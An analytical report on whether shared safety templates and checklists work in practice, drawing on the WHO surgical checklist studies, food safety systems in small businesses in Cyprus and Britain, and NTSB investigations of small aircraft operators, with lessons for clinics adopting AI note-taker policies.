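Sharing makes some of these steps more likely. A clinic that writes its own policy has to think about each sentence at least once, and the policy's reader is usually a colleague on site who knows whether the doctors review their notes. With a shared template, the clinic doesn't have to write the policy, and the reader is often in another city and less likely to know what the doctors do.

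### One checklist in eight hospitals and in 101

The best-measured case of one template with different results is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The operating room team goes through its 19 items aloud at set points before and after the operation. The items include confirming the patient's identity and the surgical site.

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist at eight pilot hospitals and published the results in 2009. The hospitals were in low-, middle- and high-income countries, according to *Checking In On The Checklist*, a report from the surgical safety charity Lifebox. The study compared patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with patients who had surgery afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell by nearly half and complications by about a third. Thousands of hospitals took up the checklist.

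Ontario then provided a much larger test. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and all the hospitals studied had introduced one by that September. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months after, leaving a gap on either side so that the changeover would not affect the figures. The study covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures, and adjusted for factors including patients' age, illnesses and type of operation.

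| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Pilot hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Ontario, inpatients only: deaths | 1.71% | 1.58% |

None of the Ontario changes in this table was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a modest benefit from the checklist. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the pilot's halving. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months of the province's surgery, which would be well worth a short conversation before each operation.

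### Why the results differed

Ontario's overall death rate before the checklist was already below the pilot hospitals' rate after it, partly because 61% of the Ontario procedures were day cases and about a fifth were eye operations. Ontario may therefore have had less room to improve, but the inpatient figures count against this explanation. Ontario's inpatients started with a death rate slightly above the pilot's, and that rate fell by less than a tenth.

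The pilot may also have overstated the effect. Urbach and colleagues point out that it had no control group, and that staff may perform better simply because they know researchers are studying them. By 2014 no randomised trial had shown that the checklist works. Published successes can also mislead. In Ontario, six of 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more, but chance alone would produce about five significant changes. Any of the six could have published its figures as a success, and the three would have had less reason to publish.

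A checklist can also be hollowed out while its reported use stays high. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% in every later period. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the study, did not find such figures believable. The way hospitals produced them gives some reason for doubt. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, typically decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the hospital reported the share of operations that counted. A yes or no for each operation cannot show whether the team rushed through the items or skipped some.

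Direct observation elsewhere shows that a "yes" on a checklist can hide many skipped items. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy et al., 2012) examined individual items at a specialist children's hospital and found that staff adhered to them poorly. *Paper: Surgical Safety Checklist* (2012), a blog post about the study, reports that in most cases the team carried out only four of the 13 items. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced and spread the checklist.

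Other hospitals show the same gap. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, included 13 studies of compliance. Teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but observed completion varied widely, and teams performed the final part, after surgery, worst. In Colorado, hospitals reported that the checklist was standard practice, while a statewide survey suggested inconsistent use. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (2015), Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues sent trained observers to 854 operations at ten hospitals. Their findings were closer to the survey than to the hospitals' reports.

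In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, most of the staff interviewed said that teams reviewed and documented the checklist incompletely and inconsistently. Several said that colleagues marked it as complete when it was not.

It is much harder to show that incomplete use is why deaths did not fall. The most direct evidence comes from a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients whose team completed the checklist had 77% lower odds of death than patients treated before it was introduced. The odds were no lower when the team completed only part of it, and 57% higher when the team completed none of it.

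Those numbers probably overstate the checklist's benefit. A team is more likely to skip the checklist when a patient arrives bleeding heavily, and that patient is more likely to die with or without it. Urbach and colleagues think this selection probably explains much of the apparent harm from not completing the list, and it could also make the results of completed cases look better than the list made them. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the pilot hospitals' results improved without complete adherence to every item, which started a debate about whether the list itself or the accompanying change in culture saved lives.

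In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach partly blamed the mandate. He said a checklist can change a hospital's culture when motivated staff develop it themselves, but a mandate may not have the same effect. This is plausible, but his study offers little support for it. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that adopted it around the deadline or later. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 ran some special programme or education to introduce the checklist.

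Team training is a more promising explanation. Ontario required no formal team training before public reporting began. Apart from the pilot, the studies that found large effects either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists covering the patient's whole stay.

It seems likely that the pilot overstated what the checklist could do and that many Ontario teams used it less fully than their hospitals reported. The Ontario data cannot separate the two explanations because nobody observed the operations. AI templates could raise the same problem, since people can blame "poor implementation" whenever a template fails. A consortium that finds no benefit from its note-taker protocol should check whether clinics followed it, which is possible only if it recorded what clinics did as well as what they reported. If most clinics followed the protocol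 and nothing improved, the protocol itself is probably at fault, and more training in how to use it would be a waste.

Hospitals can also reverse low use. ECRI (2014), a patient safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised checklist adherence from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. The hospital involved staff in customising the checklist, clarified what its items meant and standardised how teams carried it out. One original problem was that everyone expected the surgeon to lead the checklist, but nobody had specified the surgeon's role. The hospital needed higher adherence to learn whether the checklist helps, although higher adherence does not by itself mean fewer deaths.

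### What a copied template still does well

Most clinics would write a worse policy from scratch, or none at all, so these problems don't mean that every clinic should write its own.

A template gives a small organisation knowledge it has no other way to get, such as the fact that a note-taker may repeat an interpreter's mistakes. A line about that risk is useful even to a clinic that copies everything else on the form.

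A template can also set a minimum standard. A rule that staff must not paste patients' details into a public chatbot needs no local research, and a clinic that adopts it word for word is better off than one with no rule, provided somebody tells the staff. A list can also remind people to do things they know but forget on a busy day. This may be how the pilot hospitals improved despite imperfect adherence, since a team that goes through most of a list will still catch some of what it would have missed.

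Even Meyer and Rowan, who theorised decoupling, allowed for benefits like these, though they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do more good or harm overall. They thought public commitments could bind people to act in good faith, and that staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. A doctor who has signed a policy on reviewing drafts may read them a little more carefully, even if nobody checks.

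Copying the wording may matter less than it seems. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that gave Urbach and colleagues a copy of their checklist, 79 used a version from the Canadian Patient Safety Institute, four used the WHO's and nine had customised their own. The effect did not vary much with the type of checklist. Nine hospitals are too few to settle whether each organisation needs its own text, but the result does not support that idea. Among other things, the children's hospital needed to adapt who did what, which is harder to copy from another organisation.

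This suggests a different design for a shared template. Suppose 30 of the 40 questions on the note-taker form have the same answer at every clinic that uses the product. The consortium can answer those once, attach its evidence, and ask clinics to report only exceptions. The other ten should have no sample answers that a clinic could leave in, and should require specific information, such as how many drafts a named clinician compared with the recording last month. The office manager then has ten questions to work on by Friday instead of 40.

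Some clinics will still make up a number. Others will leave a box blank, and the consortium should treat a blank as a request for help. If the consortium counts the blank against the clinic's completion rate, the clinic will probably enter a number next time, but the consortium will have no reason to believe it.

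## Did ready-made safety systems work in small food businesses?

Small food businesses have dealt with this kind of paperwork for decades. European Union law requires cafés, butchers and bakeries to run a documented food safety system, and most of them are too small to employ anyone who knows how to design one. Researchers have inspected their kitchens and tested their food, so the evidence covers more than whether owners completed the forms.

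### A method made for factories

The system has to follow the principles of HACCP, short for hazard analysis and critical control points, the standard method for planning food safety. Manufacturers had used HACCP for years before the law extended it to restaurants. It has seven steps, which might look like this for a café's chicken curry:

1. List what could make the food unsafe, such as bacteria that survive in undercooked chicken.
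2. Find the steps where control matters most, called critical control points. Cooking is one of them.
3. Set a limit for each, such as 75°C in the middle of the thickest piece.
4. Decide how to monitor it, for instance by putting a probe thermometer into every batch.
5. Decide what to do when a batch misses the limit, such as cooking it for longer.
6. Check from time to time that the system works, which includes testing the thermometer.
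7. Keep records of all this.

A factory that makes one curry can manage this fairly easily, because its food technologist writes one plan that covers thousands of identical meals. A café may serve 40 dishes and change half of them on Friday, and the cook may also take payments and sign for deliveries. According to joint guidance to governments from the UN's food and health agencies (FAO and WHO), larger firms, often exporters, have adopted HACCP more widely than small ones. Small firms tend to lack time, labour, money and technical expertise.

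Britain began with a lighter version, which from 1995 required the owner of a food business to identify and control the steps critical to food safety, but not to write the analysis down. This is management-based regulation as Coglianese and Lazer described it, and it relies on the owner being able to do the analysis.

### What owners thought compliance meant

Many small food businesses could not make ready-made safety systems work. Yapp and Fairman studied about 80 small catering businesses in England and Wales for *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises* (2006). They read each business's file at the local council, interviewed the owner and assessed the premises, so they could compare what owners told them with what they found in the kitchen.

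These owners mostly thought compliance meant doing the jobs the inspector had listed at the last visit, whereas regulators think of it as a routine that a business keeps up between inspections. Over two-thirds of the owners waited for somebody else, usually the inspector, to tell them the rules and where they were breaking them. One publican tried to keep the hygiene inspectors out for as long as possible, and fixed whatever they found so that they would stay away for another 12 or 18 months.

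Owners struggled when asked to regulate themselves. A quarter had never heard of hazard analysis. Of the rest, a third had a written plan, and only half of those had ever reviewed it, so about one business in eight had a written plan and had reviewed it.

Businesses with written plans had received help from a council inspector or a consultant. Inspectors often supplied a checklist of points to include, and owners who followed it tended to see the resulting plan as the inspector's responsibility. Still, Yapp and Fairman concluded that councils using such checklists were getting the best results on hazard analysis, because most owners produced nothing on their own. Businesses that had attended a seminar or received an advisory visit also met more of the requirements, although keener owners may have been more likely to seek that help.

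Mistrust was as common as ignorance. In 83% of the businesses, the owner had chosen not to comply with something because they did not trust the inspectors and the rules. One publican could not see why cracked floor tiles mattered when nobody prepared food on the floor. An inspector told a baker to put fly screens over the windows. The baker never did, and nobody mentioned it at the next inspection, so the baker could reasonably conclude that the screens had never been important.

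About 54% of owners were short of time, and around 20% let money determine what they did about food safety. Yapp and Fairman thought both complaints had more to do with the low priority owners gave food safety. That seems plausible for a rule that mainly requires people to cook chicken properly and wash their hands, but less convincing for the heavier standards that Cyprus imposed.

### Fifty businesses in Cyprus

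Cyprus joined the EU in 2004 with an unusually small-scale food industry. An estimated 17% of its food businesses used HACCP, and more than half of the small ones did not know what it was. The government set up a compulsory scheme in which private consultants charged each business for training and help with compliance. It also went further than the EU required, first demanding a national HACCP standard, CYS 244, and then, from 2006, ISO 22000, an international standard that adds structured management, formal communication and outside audits.

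Charalambous, Fryer and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of Food Safety Management Systems in small food businesses in Cyprus*, followed 50 restaurants, tavernas, bakeries and similar businesses through the whole process between October 2005 and April 2008. None had more than 21 employees. The consultancy scheme first helped them put in place basic measures, such as sound premises and cleaning, called prerequisite programmes. It next helped each business write its own HACCP plan, then introduced the two heavier standards in turn.

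The researchers audited every business five times, once before the work began and once after each stage. The audit had 175 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the washbasins had paper towels, and took about 90 minutes. Laboratories also tested five high-risk foods from each business at every stage. The audit rows below give the median score.

| Measure | Before | Basic measures | Tailored HACCP plan | CYS 244 | ISO 22000 |
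|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises and equipment (out of 33) | 10.9 | 25.5 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Cleaning (out of 20) | 12 | 18 | 19 | 18.5 | 17 |
| Control of cooking and other processes (out of 18) | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Use of HACCP (out of 99) | 0 | 0 | 85 | 89 | 63 |
| Owners' attitude, mean score | not asked | 43.6 | 47.3 | 43.1 | 39.8 |
| Food samples that failed (of 250) | 21 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 27 |

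The remaining five audit questions asked only whether the business had samples taken, which depended largely on the laboratory staff turning up.

Most of the kitchens' improvement came before they had a HACCP plan. Cleaning scores rose by seven points at their peak, and basic measures account for six of those points and for nearly all of the rise in the premises score. The tailored plan added a little more. Cleaning then slipped under the national standard and again under ISO 22000. Over the same two stages, process control rose again and then fell to a level that was not statistically distinguishable from where it started.

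The use of HACCP fell the most, dropping 26 points between the last two audits. More than half of the 175 questions concerned HACCP, so the total score reflects the management system much more than the state of the kitchen. Cleaning also got worse under ISO 22000, but much less than the management system did.

Results from swabs of stainless steel surfaces were fairly consistent with the audits. Typical bacterial counts fell by about 70% by the time the businesses had their own HACCP plans, then nearly doubled by the end, to about 44% below their starting level. Not all of these changes were statistically significant. The food tests come closest to measuring danger to customers. Their results were slightly worse at the end than at the start, but chance could explain the differences.

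Lack of knowledge does not explain the decline. The businesses' 438 staff scored an average of 40% on a hygiene test at the start, 86% after the basic measures and 94% after the national standard. Cleaning had already begun to get worse by the time they averaged 94%.

The owners were most positive about their safety systems just after getting a tailored plan, but by the end they were more negative than at the first survey. The attitude questionnaire was a rough measure because its 14 questions fitted together poorly. However, on a separate yes-or-no question, the share of owners considering giving up the system rose from 10% at the first survey to 90% after ISO 22000.

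They also had good reason to complain about the cost. The average business spent €21,646, about half of it on building work or equipment and half on consultancy. At €65 an hour, the average consultancy bill covers around 165 hours. Some owners spent a whole year's profits and others borrowed. Charalambous and colleagues cite an English study of butchers in which putting HACCP in place cost each business only about €1,070 on average, though the government had subsidised training and advice.

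The study has two serious weaknesses. It had no control group, because every food business had to join the scheme. One of the researchers also worked as a consultant in the scheme, and the sample was the businesses assigned to that person. A consultant might rate clients' progress too generously, which could inflate the early gains. Different researchers got consistent scores when they repeated the audit, which reduces this worry a little, and the bias would not so easily explain the later decline.

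The order of the stages is another problem, because every business reached the most demanding standard last, after more than two years of visits, tests and bills. Owners might have lost interest by then even if the government had asked for nothing beyond the tailored plan. Charalambous and colleagues blame the complexity of the later standards. They are probably at least partly right, because ISO 22000 requires formal management structures and some of these firms may have only one manager. But a proper test would have kept half of the businesses on the simpler plan for comparison.

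### Safer Food, Better Business

Britain responded by simplifying the method. The Food Standards Agency, the national food regulator, worked with Salford University to develop Safer Food, Better Business, a free pack for small caterers and shops. The agency still publishes it for England and Wales.

Taylor's 2005 Salford thesis, *Application of HACCP principles in the independent restaurant sector*, describes how the pack came about. Taylor first interviewed the owners of 25 restaurants about how they handled food, what they understood and what they wrote down. The development team compared existing guidance for caterers with the international HACCP standard, built a new system to fill the gaps, and tried it in 50 randomly selected restaurants with a mentor's help. The team could keep some of the cooks' existing practices that turned out to be sound, including certain ways of judging food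 by their senses. Keeping them made sense in a trade where, as Yapp and Fairman found, many owners thought hygiene rules had little to do with real cooking.

The first of the pack's two parts is a set of sheets called safe methods, which the owner completes before opening. According to Oldham Council's *Safer Food Better Business*, the owner fills in some blanks but often just ticks a box to confirm that the business follows the example given. In effect, experts have done the hazard analysis once for all cafés, and each café checks it against what its own staff do. A new employee can follow the plainly worded handwashing page in the Food Standards Agency's *Safer food, better business for caterers* without knowing what a critical control point is. It tells staff to wash their hands after touching raw meat, emptying bins, or handling phones, door handles and money.

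The second part is a diary. The Food Standards Agency asks businesses to fill it in every day and write down anything out of the ordinary, including problems. If the fridge breaks down, the owner notes that and what the staff did with the food. On an ordinary day there is little to write, so a café doesn't have to keep recording that its fridge was cold. A separate sheet prompts the owner to look back over the diary every four weeks.

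Recording only exceptions saves time, but an empty page may mean either that nothing went wrong that day or that nobody checked. An owner can also tick the boxes without reading them, just as they can accept the sample text in any template unread.

Owners generally like the pack. In face-to-face interviews at 252 small caterers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, 92% rated it helpful or very helpful (Juliano and Service, 2015, *FSA baseline study with SME food businesses*). However, 20% agreed that they often ran out of time to complete the diary, rising to 28% in England. These answers were self-reported to an interviewer working for the regulator, so the true share with gaps in their diaries may well be higher.

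TNS BMRB's *FSA* (2015), a study of the information needs of 51 food businesses, found that they used the pack in different ways. Some kept it as a reference manual, some trained new staff with it, and some used the diary and checklists. An owner who only looks things up in the pack does not have a working safety system. Established owners often regarded hygiene as common sense and saw little reason to review their practices. Advice also tended to arrive after habits had formed, so owners used it to correct mistakes.

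There is less evidence that the pack makes kitchens cleaner. Charalambous and colleagues cite a 2008 University of Birmingham doctoral thesis as showing a significant improvement in hygiene among small caterers who used it. Taylor's evaluation also found changes in what people knew, felt and did. But the 50 restaurants in that project had mentors, so we can't tell from their results what the pack would achieve without mentoring.

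### What happened when only the paper arrived

Ipsos MORI's *Communicating for Compliance trial* (2018) came closer to addressing that question. It was a randomised trial of a letter to newly registered food businesses in 40 local authorities. The designers interviewed owners, held workshops with council staff, applied behavioural science and cut the text to a single page. The letter came with a one-page checklist of what to do to earn a high hygiene rating, the score from 0 to 5 that councils give after an inspection. The trial allocated 504 businesses to the new letter and 500 to their council's usual correspondence.

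The letter made no detectable difference. Of the businesses that received it, 76.6% earned a rating of good or very good, compared with 77.2% of the others. When the researchers later interviewed ten owners who had been sent the letter, none remembered it. They were busy opening a business and got a lot of post. They liked the letter when the researchers showed it to them again, and several said they would have used the checklist to train staff.

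The trial was too small to rule out a gain of a few percentage points, and it tested a letter and checklist, not the full pack. It does show that an owner's approval is weak evidence that a checklist works, because the opinions of those ten owners alone would have suggested that this one was a success.

Results looked better where someone came to help. *Factors constraining the implementation of hazard analysis* (Dawkins, 2015) studied small and medium-sized food businesses in Camden, in inner London. Many owners struggled to understand HACCP and were unwilling to adopt an idea that seemed alien. The council then offered practical help, including a coaching session, and more businesses put a system in place.

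The coaching focused more on carrying out the controls than on the analysis behind them. Dawkins assessed the two separately, so a café could be found to cook and chill its food properly even if its owner couldn't explain the reasoning. Customers are much safer eating there than at a café with an excellent analysis but a fridge that is too warm. But an owner who doesn't know why a control exists may not notice when a new dish needs a different one.

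This kind of help can cost less than it did in Cyprus. Public Sector Catering's *Grants for caterers to help improve food safety* (2008) reports that the Food Standards Agency gave councils nearly £1 million to help almost 5,000 businesses adopt the pack, or about £200 a business. Community groups and local colleges were among those delivering the support. The £200 excludes the owners' time and any building work. These figures describe what the agency planned to fund, so they don't show how many businesses were still using the pack a year later.

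Inspectors do much of this teaching as part of their ordinary work. Food Standards Scotland's *Research into the use and perceptions of guidance on food safety* (2026) drew on interviews with 50 food businesses and a survey of 30 council food officers. Scotland has its own pack, CookSafe, and owners who knew it often thought it came from their council, presumably because a council officer had handed it to them. Officers recommended or discussed the guidance in most of their contacts with businesses. Many owners felt comfortable asking officers questions but seldom did, because they saw little change in their day-to-day work.

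This is more positive than what Yapp and Fairman found twenty years earlier. Some of the difference may come from who agreed to take part, but the finding suggests inspectors can advise small businesses without losing their trust. It also means a pack's success depends partly on how often an officer visits, which a regulator cannot change by rewriting the pack.

### What lasted

In 2014, six years after the Cyprus study ended, the researchers went back to the 50 businesses. Five had closed. Of the 45 still trading, only seven were using HACCP, and none used either of the more demanding standards. The other 38 still used the basic measures and kept limited records.

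Nobody formally audited the kitchens on that visit, so it is unclear whether hygiene declined along with the paperwork. It is somewhat reassuring that most businesses kept the basic measures, which had brought most of the improvement seen in the earlier audits. Still, 38 businesses had dropped a plan that had cost them thousands of euros and that their owners had once liked. The plan seems to have depended on a consultant to keep it going.

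The score for premises and equipment stayed at its peak through the last audit, while the scores for cleaning and process control declined. As Charalambous and colleagues point out, an owner who has paid to improve the premises or equipment is unlikely to undo the work, even if he is fed up with the safety system. A washbasin beside the chopping board also makes it easier for cooks to wash their hands on a busy evening, whether or not anyone has filled in the diary. But they may still not wash them, and counting basins in an audit won't show whether they do.

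For small food businesses, the best-supported approach is to fix the premises, teach a short set of routines in plain language, and have someone visit the kitchen to help fit them to the work. Central hazard analysis also seems to have helped, mainly because so many owners would never have done it themselves. The case for the diary is weaker. It requires less record-keeping than full HACCP, but a fair number of owners still fall behind with it.

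Simple systems also tend to grow. West Norfolk Council's *Special edition food and safety newsletter* (2026) warns owners that the full Safer Food, Better Business pack now has more than 100 colour pages and may be expensive to print at home. Scottish owners have been shortening CookSafe themselves, sometimes with a council officer's help, and Food Standards Scotland worries that this will lead to inconsistent standards. A café that never serves shellfish can safely drop the shellfish advice, but it still needs the fridge checks, even if they are tedious. An officer who knows the kitchen can tell in a few minutes which pages it needs.

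## Did safety management systems work for small aircraft operators?

Small aircraft operators, like small cafés, get much of their safety paperwork from somebody else. Aviation has better evidence of what happens after they get it, because investigators study fatal crashes in detail and some aircraft carry recorders that show what pilots do on routine flights.

The paperwork belongs to a safety management system (SMS), an organisation's documented routine for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes four parts of an SMS in *Collision into Terrain* (2022), a report on a helicopter crash in Hawaii. At a company that sells helicopter tours, they might look like this:

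- Safety policy: the managers commit themselves to improving safety and name the person responsible for it.
- Safety risk management: the company identifies hazards, such as low cloud in a canyon, and chooses controls, such as a minimum visibility for entering it.
- Safety assurance: somebody checks whether the controls work, for instance by watching videos of past tours to see whether pilots turned back when they should have.
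- Safety promotion: the company trains its staff and keeps them talking about safety.

A small operator can get help with all of this. Vendors sell online training and ready-made forms, an industry body publishes a standard that outside auditors certify operators against, and large customers send their own auditors. But assurance is hard to buy as a standard product, because someone has to examine the operator's own flights.

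### A risk form in Calabasas

On 26 January 2020 a charter helicopter flew into cloud and crashed in Calabasas, California, killing the pilot and eight passengers. The operator, Island Express, had permission only for visual flight, which means staying out of cloud. According to the NTSB's *Rapid Descent Into Terrain* (2021), the pilot became disoriented and told a controller he was climbing while the helicopter was descending rapidly. The NTSB blamed his decision to continue into cloud, and listed the company's inadequate review and oversight of its safety processes among the contributing causes.

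Island Express had 25 employees, including six pilots. No regulation required it to have an SMS, but it had developed one in 2013 using guidance from international bodies and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A vendor supplied training, forms and templates. The company's director of operations and safety officer developed the flight risk form with input from the vendor, and the company had revised the scoring two months before the crash.

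Pilots used the form to add up points for each risk on a flight. A score below 45 counted as low risk and needed no approval. At 45 or above, a manager had to approve the flight, and at 60 or above, the company might cancel it. The pilot filled in the form about two hours before departure and scored the flight at 12.

By the time he left, a weather station on his route was reporting visibility of 2.5 miles, worse than forecast. On a new form, the visibility would have added nine points, and the special clearance he would need to fly visually through it would have added eight. The total would have been 29, which was still low, but those two items would have required him to call a manager about the weather and write down an alternative plan.

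He did not fill in a new form. The director of operations said he expected one whenever the weather changed significantly, but the company had never put this in writing. Two of its pilots knew of no guidance on when to complete the form. The director did follow up with pilots who forgot it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone checked whether the completed forms were accurate, although the company's SMS manual called for using them to track risks over time.

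None of the forms from November 2019 to January 2020 showed an elevated risk. Pilots may have scored the risk too low, or they may have cancelled the worst flights before scoring them, since Island Express cancelled 150 flights for weather in 2019, when it flew about 495 charters. Comparing a sample of forms with the weather records would have helped show which explanation was right.

It is unclear whether a second form would have saved anyone. The director had looked at the weather that morning and thought the flight could go ahead, so the NTSB doubted that he would have cancelled it. But the NTSB thought that discussing the flight and having an alternative plan might have made the pilot more willing to divert. This seems reasonable, since the pilot was trying to reach a destination with better weather and had no written plan for going anywhere else.

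Outside auditors had already noticed the gap. Three companies audited Island Express while deciding whether to use it, and one of them shared its reports. Its August 2018 audit found that Island Express was not using formal tools to measure whether its SMS worked. In October 2019, it found that Island Express did no internal evaluations and did not use its completed risk forms to analyze hazards. The NTSB reached a very similar conclusion after the crash. That customer still approved Island Express for certain daytime flights, and the NTSB found no record that Island Express put the audit findings through the corrective process in its own manual.

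A firmer condition from a customer could change how many pilots were on board. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt noted in a statement attached to the report that the oil company Chevron insisted on two pilots when it used this helicopter. The flight that crashed was for another client and had one pilot.

### An audit in Bedford

SK Travel, a private operator, had one Gulfstream jet and three employees: two pilots and a flight attendant. On 31 May 2014 the pilots tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The jet ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire, killing all seven people on board.

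The manufacturer's checklist required the pilots to move the controls through their full range before takeoff, which would have revealed the problem. According to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the jet's data recorder showed that the pilots had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

SK Travel's audit results were excellent. It belonged to a voluntary scheme, the International Standard for Business Aircraft Operations, and passed an audit of its basic SMS in 2010. In 2012 it passed the next stage, which is supposed to show that the SMS is effective. The second auditor wrote that "Best practices are consistently employed in all facets of the program".

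That auditor had not watched a flight, because SK Travel had none scheduled during the audit. The audit relied on annual simulator tests as evidence that the pilots used checklists properly. It also took place in 2012, two years before the crash, so the pilots may have been more careful then than the later recordings suggest.

The NTSB acknowledged that observing a flight might not have revealed the extent of the problem. The pilots knew the procedure and had completed their recurrent training eight months before the crash, so they would probably have followed it with an auditor watching. The recorder captured how they flew when nobody was watching, but SK Travel had no programme for reviewing the data.

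Small operators may be especially prone to this kind of drift. At a large airline, pilots regularly fly with colleagues they have never met, so they need to do things the standard way. SK Travel's two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other for years. If both stopped doing a check, neither would be surprised when the other skipped it. One of them was the chief pilot, who was responsible for making sure crews followed procedures.

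The crash also exposed a failure in how the jet had been certified. The Gulfstream's gust lock was supposed to keep the pilots from moving the throttles more than six degrees, which would have prevented the jet from gaining much speed. On nine other jets of the same model, investigators could move the throttles three to four times that far. The manufacturer had reviewed engineering drawings to show that the lock complied with the safety rule, without doing a functional test. The FAA had accepted this, so every owner of that model was relying on a safeguard that had never had a functional test.

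### How often other crews skip the check

After the Bedford crash, the NTSB asked an industry group, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), to find out how common the problem was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) pooled recorder data from 143,756 flights by 379 business aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.6% of flights and none of it on 2%.

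The Bedford pilots were therefore far worse than average, though skipping the check was fairly common. The average cannot show whether a few crews nearly always skipped it or many crews sometimes did, which would need different remedies. The data may also understate how often crews skipped the check, because only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those operators were presumably keener on safety than most.

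News of the crash had a limited effect. The share of flights with no check at all fell from an average of 2.8% before the crash to about 1.5% after the NTSB's preliminary report. But partial checks hardly changed, and the overall rate of incomplete or missing checks was 17.7% before the final report and 17.6% in the three months after it. Even after seven deaths and a widely read report, crews still skipped all or part of a check that protects their own lives, so a consortium should not expect much from emailing its members a reminder.

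### A shared manual on Kauai

A month before the Calabasas crash, a tour helicopter hit high ground on the Hawaiian island of Kauai in bad weather, killing the pilot and six passengers. The operator, Safari Aviation, had no SMS because its president thought the company was too small for one. The NTSB called this belief mistaken and asked the FAA to write guidance on scaling an SMS for small operators, with specific examples for businesses such as air tours.

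Safari did have some parts of a safety management system. Its manual included a risk form, but the president considered tours routine and used the form only for unusual flights. He also said the company had mandatory incident reporting, yet neither of the two pilots interviewed after the crash knew about it. Some of Safari's helicopters carried cameras to make souvenir videos. The chief pilot, who was flying the helicopter that crashed, had sometimes reviewed these to see how the other pilots flew, but no manager reviewed the chief pilot's videos.

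Hawaii's tour companies also shared a manual. The FAA's Honolulu office issued it in 2008, and companies had to follow it to fly tours below 1,500 feet. It required training in how to judge the islands' weather from what a pilot can see, but did not specify the training's content or how to deliver it. The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop such a course in 2007, but the FAA had still not done so by 2022, when the NTSB reported on the crash.

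Safari listed the lesson in its own training manual and taught it mainly from the shared manual's maps, photographs and minimum altitudes. The FAA inspector responsible for Safari said that this kind of training had "never really come about". A shared template can therefore lack substance before anyone fills it in, and its users may be unable to fix it. Safari, for example, could hardly have been expected to do the research for the course itself.

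The three operators had quite different paperwork, but their crashes have two things in common:

| | Island Express, Calabasas | SK Travel, Bedford | Safari, Kauai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 25, including 6 pilots | 3, including 2 pilots | 26, including 6 pilots |
| SMS | Voluntary, partly used | Voluntary, passed two audits | None |
| Risk score for the flight | Low | Low, on the factors known to the NTSB | Would have been low |
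| Chief pilot | Flying | In the cockpit as second-in-command | Flying |

A company this small has few people senior enough to check its pilots, and those people also fly, so the most senior pilot's flights can easily go unchecked.

### From a voluntary scheme to a rule

For years the FAA ran a voluntary programme in which it helped charter operators build an SMS, accepted the result and monitored it afterwards. Few operators took part. At the time of the Calabasas report, the NTSB counted 17 operators with an accepted SMS out of 1,940 charter and commuter operators, and another 158 that had applied. By February 2022 it counted 30 with an accepted SMS and 165 applicants. These numbers understate how many operators had an SMS, because some, such as Island Express, had one outside the programme.

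The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) required all charter and commuter operators, air tour companies, and certain aircraft manufacturers to have an SMS. Airlines had been under a similar rule since 2015. The 2024 rule would have covered Island Express and Safari, but not a private operator like SK Travel.

The rule took effect on 28 May 2024. The FAA had proposed giving existing charter and tour operators 24 months to comply, but extended this to 36 after public comments. That gives them until 28 May 2027, so in December 2026 it is too early to judge what the rule has achieved.

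The FAA estimated that developing and running safety management systems would cost $47.4 million a year. If the 1,940 charter and commuter operators paid all of it, they would pay an average of about $24,000 each per year. The real average should be lower because tour companies and manufacturers bear some of the cost. But the estimate leaves out the cost of fixing the hazards that operators find, which could be the larger expense for some of them, such as an operator that discovers it needs a second pilot.

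The NTSB had argued for a mandate largely because it would bring oversight. The FAA inspector assigned to Island Express knew that the company had an SMS but played no part in overseeing it. The NTSB argued that if the SMS had been mandatory, the FAA would have inspected it and given the company feedback that could have helped it implement the system fully.

The argument is sound, but it depends on having enough inspectors. When the Kauai helicopter crashed, the FAA's Honolulu office was supposed to have six operations inspectors but had two who were fully trained and two still in training. The inspector responsible for Safari also oversaw nine other charter operators and several businesses of other kinds, and had not identified Safari as high-risk.

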